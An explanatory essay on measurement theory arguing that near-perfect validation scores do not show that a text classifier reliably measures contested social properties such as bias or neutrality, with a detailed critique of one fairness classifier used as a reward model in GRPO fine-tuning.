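# Why near-perfect validation scores for a text classifier do not establish that it measures a social property reliably

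## What a validation score reports and what it is asked to prove

A text classifier is a program that sorts passages of text into fixed categories, as a spam filter does with email. Researchers and companies now also build classifiers for social properties, such as whether a comment is toxic, a news article is biased, or a chatbot's reply is neutral. To show that a classifier works, they run it on human-labelled examples that were not used in its training and report how often it agrees with the labels. When agreement is near-perfect, many treat the classifier's output as a measurement of toxicity, bias or neutrality. Near-perfect agreement is evidence that the classifier can reproduce the labels, but showing that it measures the property itself requires other kinds of evidence.

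### Training, testing and the four scores

To build a classifier, researchers collect texts and have people assign each one a category. Jurafsky and Martin call these human decisions gold labels in their textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the gold labels on the training examples as closely as possible. The simplest algorithms count words. If "boring" appears mostly in negative film reviews, it becomes evidence for the category "negative". Newer classifiers start from a language model that has already processed a lot of text, and training adjusts its internal weights, so they can also use word order and context. Both kinds are trained to match the gold labels and can use any pattern that predicts them.

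A classifier can match its training examples by memorising them, so researchers test it on labelled examples held out from training. The textbook procedure divides the labelled data into a training set, a development set for tuning the classifier and choosing between versions, and a test set that nobody uses until the final version is ready. A researcher who picks the best of several versions on one set and reports its score on that same set will tend to overstate how good the classifier is. Where labelled data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been left out once, and average the results. Under either procedure, the held-out examples usually come from the same sources as the training examples and are labelled by the same annotators under the same instructions.

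To see how the scores work, suppose annotators labelled 1,000 held-out comments and called 100 of them biased. The classifier flags 90 comments, 80 of which the annotators also called biased.

| | Annotators: biased | Annotators: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: biased | 80 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Classifier: not biased | 20 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all comments on which the classifier and the annotators agree, or (80 + 890) / 1,000 = 0.970. Precision is the share of flagged comments that the annotators also called biased, or 80 / 90 = 0.889. Recall is the share of comments the annotators called biased that the classifier also flagged, or 80 / 100 = 0.800. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR / (P + R) = 0.842. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average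 would be, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Accuracy alone can mislead when one category is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" has an accuracy of 99.99% but finds none of the 100, so its recall is zero.

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which category the researcher calls positive. If "not biased" is the positive category in the table above, precision becomes 890 / 910, recall 890 / 900 and F1 0.983, even though the predictions are the same.

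Any of these four figures is a validation score when it is computed on held-out examples. All four are calculated from the same four cells, in a table whose columns are the annotators' labels, which may differ from whether the comments really are biased. This difference hardly matters for spam, because the person who receives an email is close to being the final authority on whether they wanted it. It is less clear who the final authority on bias would be.

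### Reliability, validity and disputed concepts

Social scientists call a property like bias a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as the words a journalist chose. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies two standard questions to such measurements: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" The first is about reliability, the consistency of a score when the same thing is measured again under conditions that should not matter. The second is about construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, similarly associates random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. In everyday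 English, someone who says that a tool "measures bias reliably" usually means both that it gives steady answers and that the answers are about bias.

Jacobs and Wallach also describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that it has several theoretical understandings, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. Informed people can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about fairness, so no single set of labels will satisfy everyone. Neutrality and bias are also contested in this sense.

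A chatbot that declines to answer a question about abortion could count as neutral by one standard and not by another. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal among eight techniques for approximating political neutrality. It also argues that full neutrality is out of reach, partly because taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger and because a moderate view is itself a political position. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the neutral response as the one that wins the most approval from people on opposing sides while keeping their approval equal, and notes that a refusal could have no slant and still fail that standard. An annotator who accepts refusal as an approximation of neutrality could therefore label the response neutral, while one who applies the approval standard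 could decline to, and neither would have made a mistake.

Philosophers made a similar point well before chatbots. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that no institution could satisfy all three. He thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible because educational institutions inevitably skew the social climate around them.

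In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles from a set of 300 for four kinds of bias, using randomly assigned definitions. For "linguistic bias" they used three definitions from the research literature. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Making a definition longer without changing its content had little effect. When four language models did the same task, the gaps between definitions of linguistic bias were wider for each model than for the human raters.

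These are shifts in averages, and people working from the same definition also differed considerably. The choice of definition mattered much less for political bias. Still, two teams could collect labels under different definitions, train classifiers that each get an excellent F1 on their own held-out articles, and end up with classifiers that give different answers about how biased the news is. Neither team would see the disagreement in its F1, because each checks its classifier only against its own labels.

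Contested concepts can still be measured. Stray and colleagues fixed a definition and tested it with ratings from 7,434 participants on 20 divisive American issues. On every issue, they found at least one AI response that people on both sides approved of at high rates. Many individual cases are also undisputed. Hardly anyone would call it neutral to write that everybody from a certain province is a thief. People disagree about borderline texts, such as an accurate statistic about regional crime, or a stereotype that the writer repeats in order to reject it. The value of a high score depends partly on how often such texts occur in the held-out set and who decided their labels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels against which to check a measurement. They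 add that a set of labels may be in common use even though nobody has validated it sufficiently.

### The fairness classifier of Deng and Ji

*Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (Deng and Ji, November 2025) goes from a high validation score to a claim of reliable measurement in a few sentences. Deng and Ji wanted to make a language model produce fewer discriminatory replies about people's region, ethnicity or occupation in China. They had good reason to build their own tools, because the best-known bias datasets are in English and concern the prejudices most visible in Western societies. Few resources cover, for instance, attitudes to people from particular Chinese provinces.

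Researchers used the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to generate prompts about regions and responses to them, then added more from ChatGPT and Claude for variety. They labelled each item by hand as "neutral" or "discriminatory" and noted which regional or ethical attribute it concerned. They also included some ordinary questions about regions so that the mention of a place would not by itself reveal the label. The dataset contained roughly 3,000 to 4,000 prompt-response pairs, all in English.

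Deng and Ji trained the classifier on an annotated dataset of this kind to separate biased from neutral content. They started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained language model of modest size often used for classification, and trained it for five passes over the data. On the validation set it reached an accuracy of 0.9967, a precision of 1.0000, a recall of 0.9933 and an F1 of 0.9966, figures that a single wrong answer in 300 would produce. They concluded from the F1 that the probability the classifier gives to "neutral" is "a reliable approximation of ethical neutrality". They added that this probability is minimally sensitive to input noise, such as typing errors, and to variation in tokenisation (how software splits text into the short pieces a model processes).

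The classifier then went to work as part of a reward model, a scoring function whose output serves as the training signal for another model. The language model in training, known as the policy, was Llama 3.1 from Meta. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For every prompt the policy generates several replies (four, in this study), the reward function gives each a number, and training makes the replies that beat their group's average more likely in future. Leaving aside a little random noise, the reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* was

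R = (w_fair × P_neutral(y) + w_form × Form(x, y)) / (w_fair + w_form)

Here P_neutral is the classifier's probability that the reply is neutral. Form is a weighted sum of five other qualities: relevance to the prompt (30%), suitable length and completeness (25%), not copying the prompt (20%), fluency (15%) and not repeating phrases (10%). Fairness rose from a third of the total weight in the first 30% of training to half in the middle and about 64% in the last 30%, so for much of the run the classifier's output was the largest single influence on what the policy learned.

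The formula's fairness term takes only the reply as input, although the researchers labelled pairs of prompt and response. A reply such as "Yes, that is generally true" may be harmless or discriminatory depending on the question it answers. Deng and Ji do not discuss this.

They report that after training, Llama 3.1's fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93, its fluency score fell from 0.88 to 0.87, and its relevance score rose from 0.81 to 0.84. They conclude from the fairness score that the training reduced biased responses, and from the fluency and relevance scores that it did so without harming the quality of the writing.

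Deng and Ji do not give enough information to check that interpretation. They do not say how they separated the validation set from the training data, or how large it was. The separation matters more than usual because they describe giving each prompt both a biased and a neutral response, and making altered copies of prompts by swapping in synonyms, adding spelling variations and translating the text into another language and back. If versions of the same prompt were in both sets, the validation set was easier than it looks. They also do not say how many people labelled the data, how those people defined "discriminatory", or how often they agreed. It is also unclear which category they treated as positive. If it was "discriminatory", then perfect precision and slightly lower recall mean that the classifier's few errors were discriminatory texts that it labelled neutral, and errors of that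 kind would give the policy a high reward for a bad reply. If it was "neutral", the errors were neutral texts that it labelled discriminatory.

The paper reports no test of the classifier on data from any other source. It names four established English-language bias benchmarks (CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BOLD and BBQ) and two Chinese resources (CHBias and ToxiChat-CN), but gives no results on any of them. The English benchmarks' poor cultural fit is a fair reason not to rely on them, though it applies less to the Chinese resources. The paper also gives no robustness test to support its statement about tokenisation and noise. A natural starting point would have been to use the altered prompts, running the classifier on the original and altered versions of each item to see whether its answer changed.

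The final result has even less evidence behind it. Deng and Ji report no human ratings of the trained model's replies, and their discussion mentions "qualitative observations" without including any. They also do not state which instrument produced the fairness figures of 0.74 and 0.93, or on how many prompts. The classifier is the only measure of fairness they define, so the figures are most likely its average output. If so, the same classifier both set the reward and graded the result. The trained model may well be fairer than the original, but the published evidence does not settle whether it is.

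### A common inference

This paper is not unusual. Jacobs and Wallach observed that computer scientists focus mainly on how well a model predicts new data, whereas quantitative social scientists typically ask about reliability and construct validity. They also observed that people in computing are often inclined to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai, Pangakis and colleagues (2024) write that machine-learning researchers appear "to jump straight" from a broad idea to an instrument, with little or no explicit definition in between.

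Surveys of research on bias support this. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) found that papers about the same language task often used "bias" in substantially different and sometimes inconsistent senses. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from four leading groups of venues and found that 155 of them (82%) had no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. That count does not show how many of the researchers treated a high F1 as proof. But without a definition, researchers have little besides such a score to support a claim that a classifier measures bias.

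*BiasGRPO*, by Reddy, Yang and Zhai, also uses GRPO to reduce social bias in language models, but it starts from the more guarded premise that social bias "lacks a single ground truth".

Together, Deng and Ji's sentence about ethical neutrality and their use of the classifier involve at least eight claims. Their validation score establishes the first and supports the rest to varying degrees.

1. On the validation set, the classifier's decisions matched the researchers' labels almost every time.
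2. It would match them about as often on fresh examples produced in the same way.
3. Other careful annotators would have given those examples the same labels.
4. The labels, and whatever patterns the classifier found in order to predict them, correspond to discrimination and neutrality. They do not merely reflect the way chatbots write when someone asks them for a discriminatory answer.
5. The agreement carries over to other texts, including things people write and the replies of Llama 3.1.
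6. Changes that leave the meaning of a text alone, such as a typing error or a different tokenisation, leave the classifier's output more or less alone too.
7. The probability is meaningful as a quantity, so that a reply with 0.9 is more neutral than a reply with 0.7. Accuracy and F1 register only which side of a cut-off each text falls on, and a classifier could score perfectly on both while the differences among its probabilities meant nothing.
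8. The probability goes on tracking neutrality after thousands of training steps have pushed a language model towards whatever makes it rise.

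## The argument from measurement theory

Psychologists faced a question similar to whether a classifier measures neutrality or only reproduces its labels in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what evidence a published test needs. Some tests were easy to check. An employer who has applicants handle blocks wants to predict how well they will do the job, and can later compare the test results with their performance. Psychologists call an outcome like job performance a criterion. Tests of anxiety or hostility were harder to check because no single outcome amounts to being anxious or hostile.

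*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that comparing a test with a criterion is enough when people accept the criterion as an adequate definition of what the test should measure. Where no such criterion exists, researchers have to gather other evidence, a process the paper calls construct validation. In the usual test of a classifier, the held-out labels are the criterion. A high score therefore supports the claim that the classifier measures a social property, such as neutrality, only to the extent that there are already grounds for trusting the labels.

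### A network of predictions

A criterion can be as doubtful as the test it is used to validate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid because, though easy-going on the whole, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the disagreement does not show which measure is wrong. Agreement would have shown that both measures pick up something in common, but not that it is rigidity.

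Cronbach and Meehl judge what a test measures by using a nomological network, the lawlike connections that a theory draws between a construct, other constructs and observable things. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation can be reported without deciding what the test measures, but using it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires considering other explanations, such as that the test measures academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

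A theory of neutrality would make predictions of this kind too. A neutrality score should fall when a writer adds a slur against people from Henan, and it should hardly change when the writer changes only the province named in a harmless remark. A validation score tests neither prediction unless the held-out set contains pairs of texts that differ in these ways.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a correlation can be too high. Children's scores on intelligence tests rise with age, so test items should correlate with age, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age in a primary school would be suspect, because some younger children ought to do better than some older ones. Something similar may apply to bias. If informed people dispute the borderline cases, a classifier tested on many of them should fail to match a fair number of the labels. Deng and Ji's F1 of 0.9966 suggests that their validation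 set held few such cases, that the labellers followed a very consistent rule, or that something easier to detect than bias separated the two categories, but the score alone doesn't show which.

### From psychological tests to classifiers

Forty years later, Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), gathered the various kinds of evidence into a single scheme. He held that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and never to the test as such, and he applied this to any coding or summary of consistent behaviour, which would include the output of a classifier. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of the construct, or because something outside the construct affects the scores. An example of the second failure is a test with clues in its format that let people answer correctly without the knowledge it should measure. Messick distinguished six aspects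 of construct validity. Applied to a neutrality classifier, they look roughly like this:

| Aspect | Question about the classifier | What a validation score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the labelled texts cover the kinds of bias that matter? | Nothing, since it takes the texts as given |
| Substantive | Does the classifier respond to what makes a text biased? | Very little |
| Structural | Does it combine the signs of bias as the definition requires, for example when one slur appears in a balanced paragraph? | Little, unless the set contains such texts |
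| Generalisability | Does the interpretation hold for other texts, groups and settings? | Evidence about fresh texts from the same pool |
| External | Does the score relate to other measures as a theory of bias predicts? | One relation, with the labels |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Nothing |

Messick allowed a researcher who cannot obtain one kind of evidence to rely more on others, provided that the evidence as a whole makes a convincing argument. But he also wrote that validity cannot rest on any one kind alone.

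Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to computing, and they illustrate it with a case from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Many chose the patients with models that predict future costs, assuming that the people who need the most care will cost the most. But patients with less access to care cost less at the same level of need, and in the United States these were disproportionately Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach recount, found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the mistake was choosing to predict costs. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish success on held-out data from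 predictive validity, which concerns whether a measure predicts the outside facts it ought to predict.

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. Researchers start with a broad idea, such as text that demeans a social group, and narrow it to an explicit definition, for instance by listing patterns like comparing the group to animals or to a disease. They then build instruments, such as annotation guidelines and classifiers, and use them to obtain measurements. A validation score measures how closely a classifier's results match those of people following the guidelines. It cannot reveal a fault in the definition that both instruments share, or a mistake in applying it that affects both sets of results.

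### How label errors carry over

Simple arithmetic shows how much the quality of the labels matters. Suppose a fixed definition of neutrality gives every text a correct answer, either neutral or not neutral. Let e1 be the share of texts on which the classifier differs from the label, and e2 the share on which the label differs from the correct answer.

If neither difference occurs on a text, the classifier is right. If exactly one occurs, it is wrong. If both occur, it is right by accident, because with only two possible answers, departing from a wrong label gives the correct one. Writing b for the share of texts on which both occur,

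classifier's error rate = e1 + e2 − 2b

The classifier's true error rate lies between |e1 − e2| and e1 + e2. It is highest, at e1 + e2, when b is zero, and it cannot fall below |e1 − e2| because b cannot exceed the smaller of e1 and e2.

Deng and Ji's accuracy of 0.9967 makes e1 about 0.0033, or one text in 300. Suppose that 20% of the labels were wrong, so that 240 of the 300 texts had correct labels and 60 did not. If the one label the classifier disagreed with was wrong, the classifier would be right on 241 texts. If that label was correct, it would be right on 239. Its accuracy as a measure of neutrality would be between 79.7% and 80.3%, while its validation accuracy would still be 99.67%.

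The 20% is only an illustration. Deng and Ji give no error rate for their labels, and the true rate may be much lower. The table shows how the range changes with label quality for two classifiers, one that almost always matches the labels and one that matches them 85% of the time.

| Share of labels that are wrong | True accuracy if the classifier matches 99.67% of labels | True accuracy if it matches 85% of labels |
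|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% to 99.3% | 84% to 86% |
| 5% | 94.7% to 95.3% | 80% to 90% |
| 20% | 79.7% to 80.3% | 65% to 95% |

A classifier that matches its labels almost perfectly is about as good as they are, whether they are good or bad. If the labels are poor, a classifier that often disagrees with them could be considerably better or worse than they are.

A match of 99.67% with the held-out labels is evidence that the annotators made few random errors, provided that the held-out texts were really separate from the training data. If the annotators had mislabelled one text in ten at random, a classifier could not have predicted which held-out labels were wrong and would have matched only about 90% of them. The score is not evidence against systematic errors, however. If the annotators marked every crime statistic about a region as discriminatory, including statistics in a fair discussion,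 a classifier could learn to do the same and score very well.

### Whose definition counts

The calculation assumed a fixed definition, but people dispute the definition of neutrality. The philosopher W. B. Gallie explained why such disputes can last. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) compares two statements about a picture. Someone who denies that it "is painted in oils" normally agrees with the speaker about what painting in oils means, and they can examine the paint, whereas someone who denies that it is "a work of art" may have a different idea of art.

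Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve. They all admire the same past players, but for different aspects of their bowling. Each team's supporters have respectable reasons for calling their own side the champions, and no general principle can decide between them. Gallie thought "democracy" works in much the same way. Some people mean mainly the power to remove a government, while others put equal access to office or continuous participation by citizens first. He contrasted this with science, where researchers share methods for choosing between rival hypotheses.

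Gallie listed seven conditions for such a concept. It must express a favourable judgement of something complex, whose parts people can rank differently and whose standards may shift with circumstances. Each side must know that others contest its use. Competing uses must also descend from a shared model, and the competition must plausibly help to sustain what that model achieved. "Neutral" meets most of these conditions fairly well when people apply it to journalism or chatbots. It is less clear that its uses descend from a shared model, though Gallie admitted that art does not meet that condition in any simple way either. A sceptic could say that people who argue about neutrality are using one word for several different things. Either way, a researcher who measures neutrality has to say which meaning the labels follow.

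The e2 in the previous calculation has a separate value for each definition. Suppose two definitions give different answers on 20% of texts, perhaps because only one counts a refusal as neutral. Labels that follow the first definition perfectly have an e2 of zero under that definition and 0.20 under the other. The same classifier is then 99.67% accurate for readers who use the first definition and about 80% accurate for those who use the second. Better annotation cannot fix this, because any label on a disputed text conflicts with one of the definitions. Any set of labels must therefore conflict with at least one definition on at least 10% of all texts.

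Cronbach and Meehl described a version of this in psychology. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the second will accept a test on the same evidence that leads the first to reject it. They advised researchers to state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Jacobs and Wallach note that researchers in some traditions refuse to validate a measure until everyone shares one understanding of the construct. They consider it more practical for researchers to state which understanding they have chosen. Without such a statement, annotators have to choose for themselves. Wallach and colleagues give the example of the bias benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose high-level definitions left crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

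### Right answers by the wrong route

Even if everyone accepts the definition and every label is correct, a classifier could match the labels by detecting something that merely accompanies bias. Pita (2026) makes this argument in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* about large language models that code texts for social scientists, assigning categories ("codes") such as "expresses moral concern about harm". Pita argues that a model can assign the right codes by detecting a correlate of the construct, and that agreement with human coders cannot expose this.

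Every validation score depends only on the classifier's answers and the labels, so two classifiers that give the same answers on the held-out set get the same score, even if they respond to different features of the text. Suppose the chatbots that wrote Deng and Ji's discriminatory examples tended to open them with "People from this province are", and the neutral examples rarely began that way. A classifier that had learned only to spot this opening would do as well on the held-out set as one that had learned to recognise discrimination, but it would label a prejudiced reply with a different opening as neutral.

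Pita cites a clear demonstration by McCoy and colleagues from a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual data, when two sentences share most of their words, one tends to follow from the other. McCoy and colleagues trained several models on the task and then tested them on sentence pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell below 10%, while guessing would have given 50% and human annotators reached 97%.

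Human coders can rely on the same correlate as the model. In a study by Matz and colleagues that Pita also discusses, ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. The human and machine ratings had correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. This is a single study and all the correlations are low, but it shows that humans and a model can agree partly because they make the same mistake.

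Pita concludes that agreement with the labels is evidence of reliability but not of construct validity. This seems too strong. If careful people with a clear definition supplied the labels, matching them is some evidence that the classifier tracks the construct, and it counts as such in Messick's scheme. One of Pita's own examples supports using trained classifiers. Ashwin and colleagues had language models code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. In ten of the nineteen categories, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. The errors of a conventional model trained on the sociologists' codes varied this way in only one.

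How a classifier reaches its answers matters even when they are right, because it may rely on a correlate of the construct, which does no harm only as long as the two stay correlated. A mercury thermometer also relies on a correlate, but physical theory explains why the height of the mercury tracks temperature and when it will stop doing so. We have no such explanation for a classifier if we don't know how it reaches its answers. The danger is therefore greatest where the texts change, and Deng and Ji's training procedure was designed to change them. Pita proposes making the classifier's reasoning visible by breaking the construct into separate questions that the model must answer with evidence from the text.

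### If neutrality is whatever the annotators marked

An operationalist would reject this argument because they hold that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. A text is neutral if annotators who followed the guidelines marked it neutral, so e2 is zero by definition and a classifier that matches 99.67% of the labels is 99.67% accurate about neutrality. Versions of this view were common in psychology when Cronbach and Meehl wrote. They quote Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, though they add that she elsewhere comes close to their own position. The view is attractive for a contested concept because it replaces endless argument about its meaning with a procedure anyone can inspect.

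Deng and Ji wanted scores for replies that no annotator had seen, but if neutrality is what the annotators marked, an unmarked reply is neither neutral nor biased. An operationalist who defines neutrality as what the annotators *would* mark is making a prediction about new cases, and that prediction needs its own evidence. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who must predict how people will behave in situations where nobody has tried the test.

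Strict operationalism also implies that annotators cannot be wrong. But research teams correct slips and rewrite guidelines that produce odd results, which makes sense only if a label can be mistaken. An operationalist also could not explain how a measure comes to surpass the standard that first justified it. Cronbach and Meehl describe this happening with temperature. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as stable melting points. Eventually physicists had a theory to explain why it worked.

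An operationalist could accept these points and describe the classifier's output as the probability that these annotators, under these guidelines, would have labeled a reply neutral. For texts like those in the validation set, a near-perfect score strongly supports treating the classifier's yes-or-no answers as predictions of the annotators' labels. But this is a much weaker claim than "a reliable approximation of ethical neutrality", and it doesn't explain why someone worried about discrimination should care about these annotators' labels.

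### If human judgement is the best standard available

Many practitioners would offer a more modest defence, accepting that labels are imperfect but saying that nobody has anything better. This defence has a lot of merit. Bias is a matter of human concern, so a score unrelated to human judgement could hardly be called a bias score. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions and would have discarded if it had not. A classifier that fails to match careful labels is usually a poor measure, and a high validation score removes that objection.

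Even if checking a classifier against labelled data is the best single test of its validity, it is not sufficient. Wallach and colleagues, replying to researchers who ask whether this check is enough, call it "a single, very narrow definition of validity" and recommend adding other kinds of evidence. Researchers can gather that evidence without first settling the correct label for every text. For example, they can test whether scores change when a text's meaning changes, or whether the scores track mere hostility instead of bias against a group.

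More evidence of the same kind may not help to validate a classifier. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. COMPAS scores would probably agree well with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement creates a false sense of security. Agreement between a bias classifier and a second group of annotators would be misleading in the same way if those annotators shared the first group's blind spots.

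How much further evidence to collect depends partly on how the score will be used. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how valid is valid enough, but they ask for more evidence when the stakes are high. A score that a researcher uses to find articles worth reading needs less evidence than one that determines what a language model learns to generate.

### What only data can settle

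This reasoning shows that a gap can exist between a validation score and a construct, but it does not show that any particular classifier is bad. The size of the gap cannot be determined from the score alone, and the bound needs a value for e2, which theory does not provide. The gap may be negligible if annotators rarely err under a clear definition and no convenient correlate separates the categories. In one of their examples, Cronbach and Meehl give only a wide range, and even that required two outside measures. A supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not creativity, and 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations suggests that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant and at least 36% is relevant, so creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of it.

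Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, measured one such gap. They studied 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, whose authors had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A language model used each submission to rate, from 0 to 5, the author's concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance they attached to explainable AI. The ratings were almost identical across five runs, with a consistency coefficient above 0.99, but their correlations with the authors' survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

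The 0.99 measures agreement between repeated runs, whereas a validation score measures agreement with human labels, so the study does not show that a high F1 can accompany correlations this low. The model's ratings were not necessarily wrong, either. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that the model rated how prominently a public document expressed a concern, while the survey asked how strongly people felt it. Business associations, for instance, scored about one point higher on concern in their submissions than in their survey answers. The model's ratings might suit a study of how lobby groups present themselves, but they would have badly misled someone who wanted to know what the groups believed.

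## What a few hundred test items can and cannot show

Even if every label is correct and people use the classifier only on texts from the same source as the held-out set, a validation score is still an estimate from a sample. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025), a guide for education researchers, treats this as a problem of "statistical validity", separate from whether the labels capture the construct. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann calculated the uncertainty in such estimates for classifiers from the scientific literature and for a classification competition. They found that it was often surprisingly large and concluded that some of the published classifiers may be misleading.

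### One error in about 300 texts

Deng and Ji do not report the size of their validation set, but it can be estimated from their four scores. A precision of 1.0000 means no false positives, because even one would have lowered the rounded score unless the classifier had flagged about 20,000 texts. If the classifier missed one positive text, a recall of 0.9933 requires 149 or 150 positive texts, and only 149 gives an F1 that rounds to 0.9966. With one error, an accuracy of 0.9967 implies a set of 299 to 307 texts. The most likely size is therefore 300 texts, with 149 positive and 151 negative, which would be a tenth of a dataset of 3,000. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and multiples also fit, such as two misses in a set of about 600.

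A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 299 right answers out of 300, the interval for accuracy runs from about 98.2% to 99.99%. The lower end is 98.2% because a classifier with that true accuracy would still have about a one in forty chance of making at most one error on 300 texts. The validation score is therefore compatible with an error rate of one text in 55 or one in 12,000. With two errors on 600 texts, the interval would narrow to between 98.8% and 99.96%.

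These intervals assume the texts are independent. Deng and Ji gave each prompt both a biased and a neutral response, so 300 texts may come from only 150 prompts, and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

An accuracy of 98.2% would still be excellent for most purposes. But some uses depend on one kind of error, and each kind is estimated from only part of the test set. Recall is estimated from 149 texts, and the lower end of its interval is 96.3%. For false positives, the rule of three gives a quick estimate. If an error never occurs in *n* trials, its true rate could still be about 3/*n*. This is because an error with rate *f* has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ of never occurring, which falls to 5% when *f* is roughly 3/*n*. With 151 negative texts, 3/*n* is just under 2%. A classifier that wrongly flags one neutral text in fifty would have perfect precision on a set like this about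 one time in twenty.

### When biased texts are rare

About half of the reconstructed validation set is positive. If "positive" means biased, which Deng and Ji do not say, the classifier could perform very differently on 10,000 texts of which 1% are biased. With a recall of 0.993, it would find about 99 of the 100 biased texts. If its false positive rate is 2%, it would also flag 198 of the 9,900 neutral ones. Only a third of the 297 flagged texts would be biased, although precision on the validation set was 1.0000.

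The classifier has not become any worse, but its precision depends on how common each category is, which need not be true of its recall or false positive rate. The 2% false positive rate is also at the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the data, so the table adds two lower rates and keeps recall at 0.993.

| True false positive rate | Chance of no false positives in 151 neutral texts | Precision if 50% of texts are biased | Precision if 10% are biased | Precision if 1% are biased |
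|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 99.5% | 95.7% | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 98.0% | 84.7% | 33% |

The three classifiers are hard to tell apart on a balanced set, but when few of the texts are biased, one is a useful detector and another is wrong about most of the texts it flags. By the rule of three, showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 neutral texts with no false positives, which is ten times the size of the whole reconstructed set.

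Testing on a random sample of the real texts would give the right mix, but the sample would include few examples of a rare category. If 1% of texts are biased, 300 random texts contain about three biased ones. A classifier that finds only 37% of biased texts would catch all three about one time in twenty and get a recall of 1.00. Tomás-Valiente, in *Uncertain performance*, shows that test sets of typical size give very noisy and often uninformative estimates, especially for rare categories such as hateful tweets. He proposes grouping texts by the classifier's predicted probability and choosing how many to sample from each group, so that annotators spend more of their time on the texts whose labels are most informative. In simulations, this made the estimates more precise without biasing them. He also explains how to calculate in advance how large a test set has to be.

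### From single texts to comparisons

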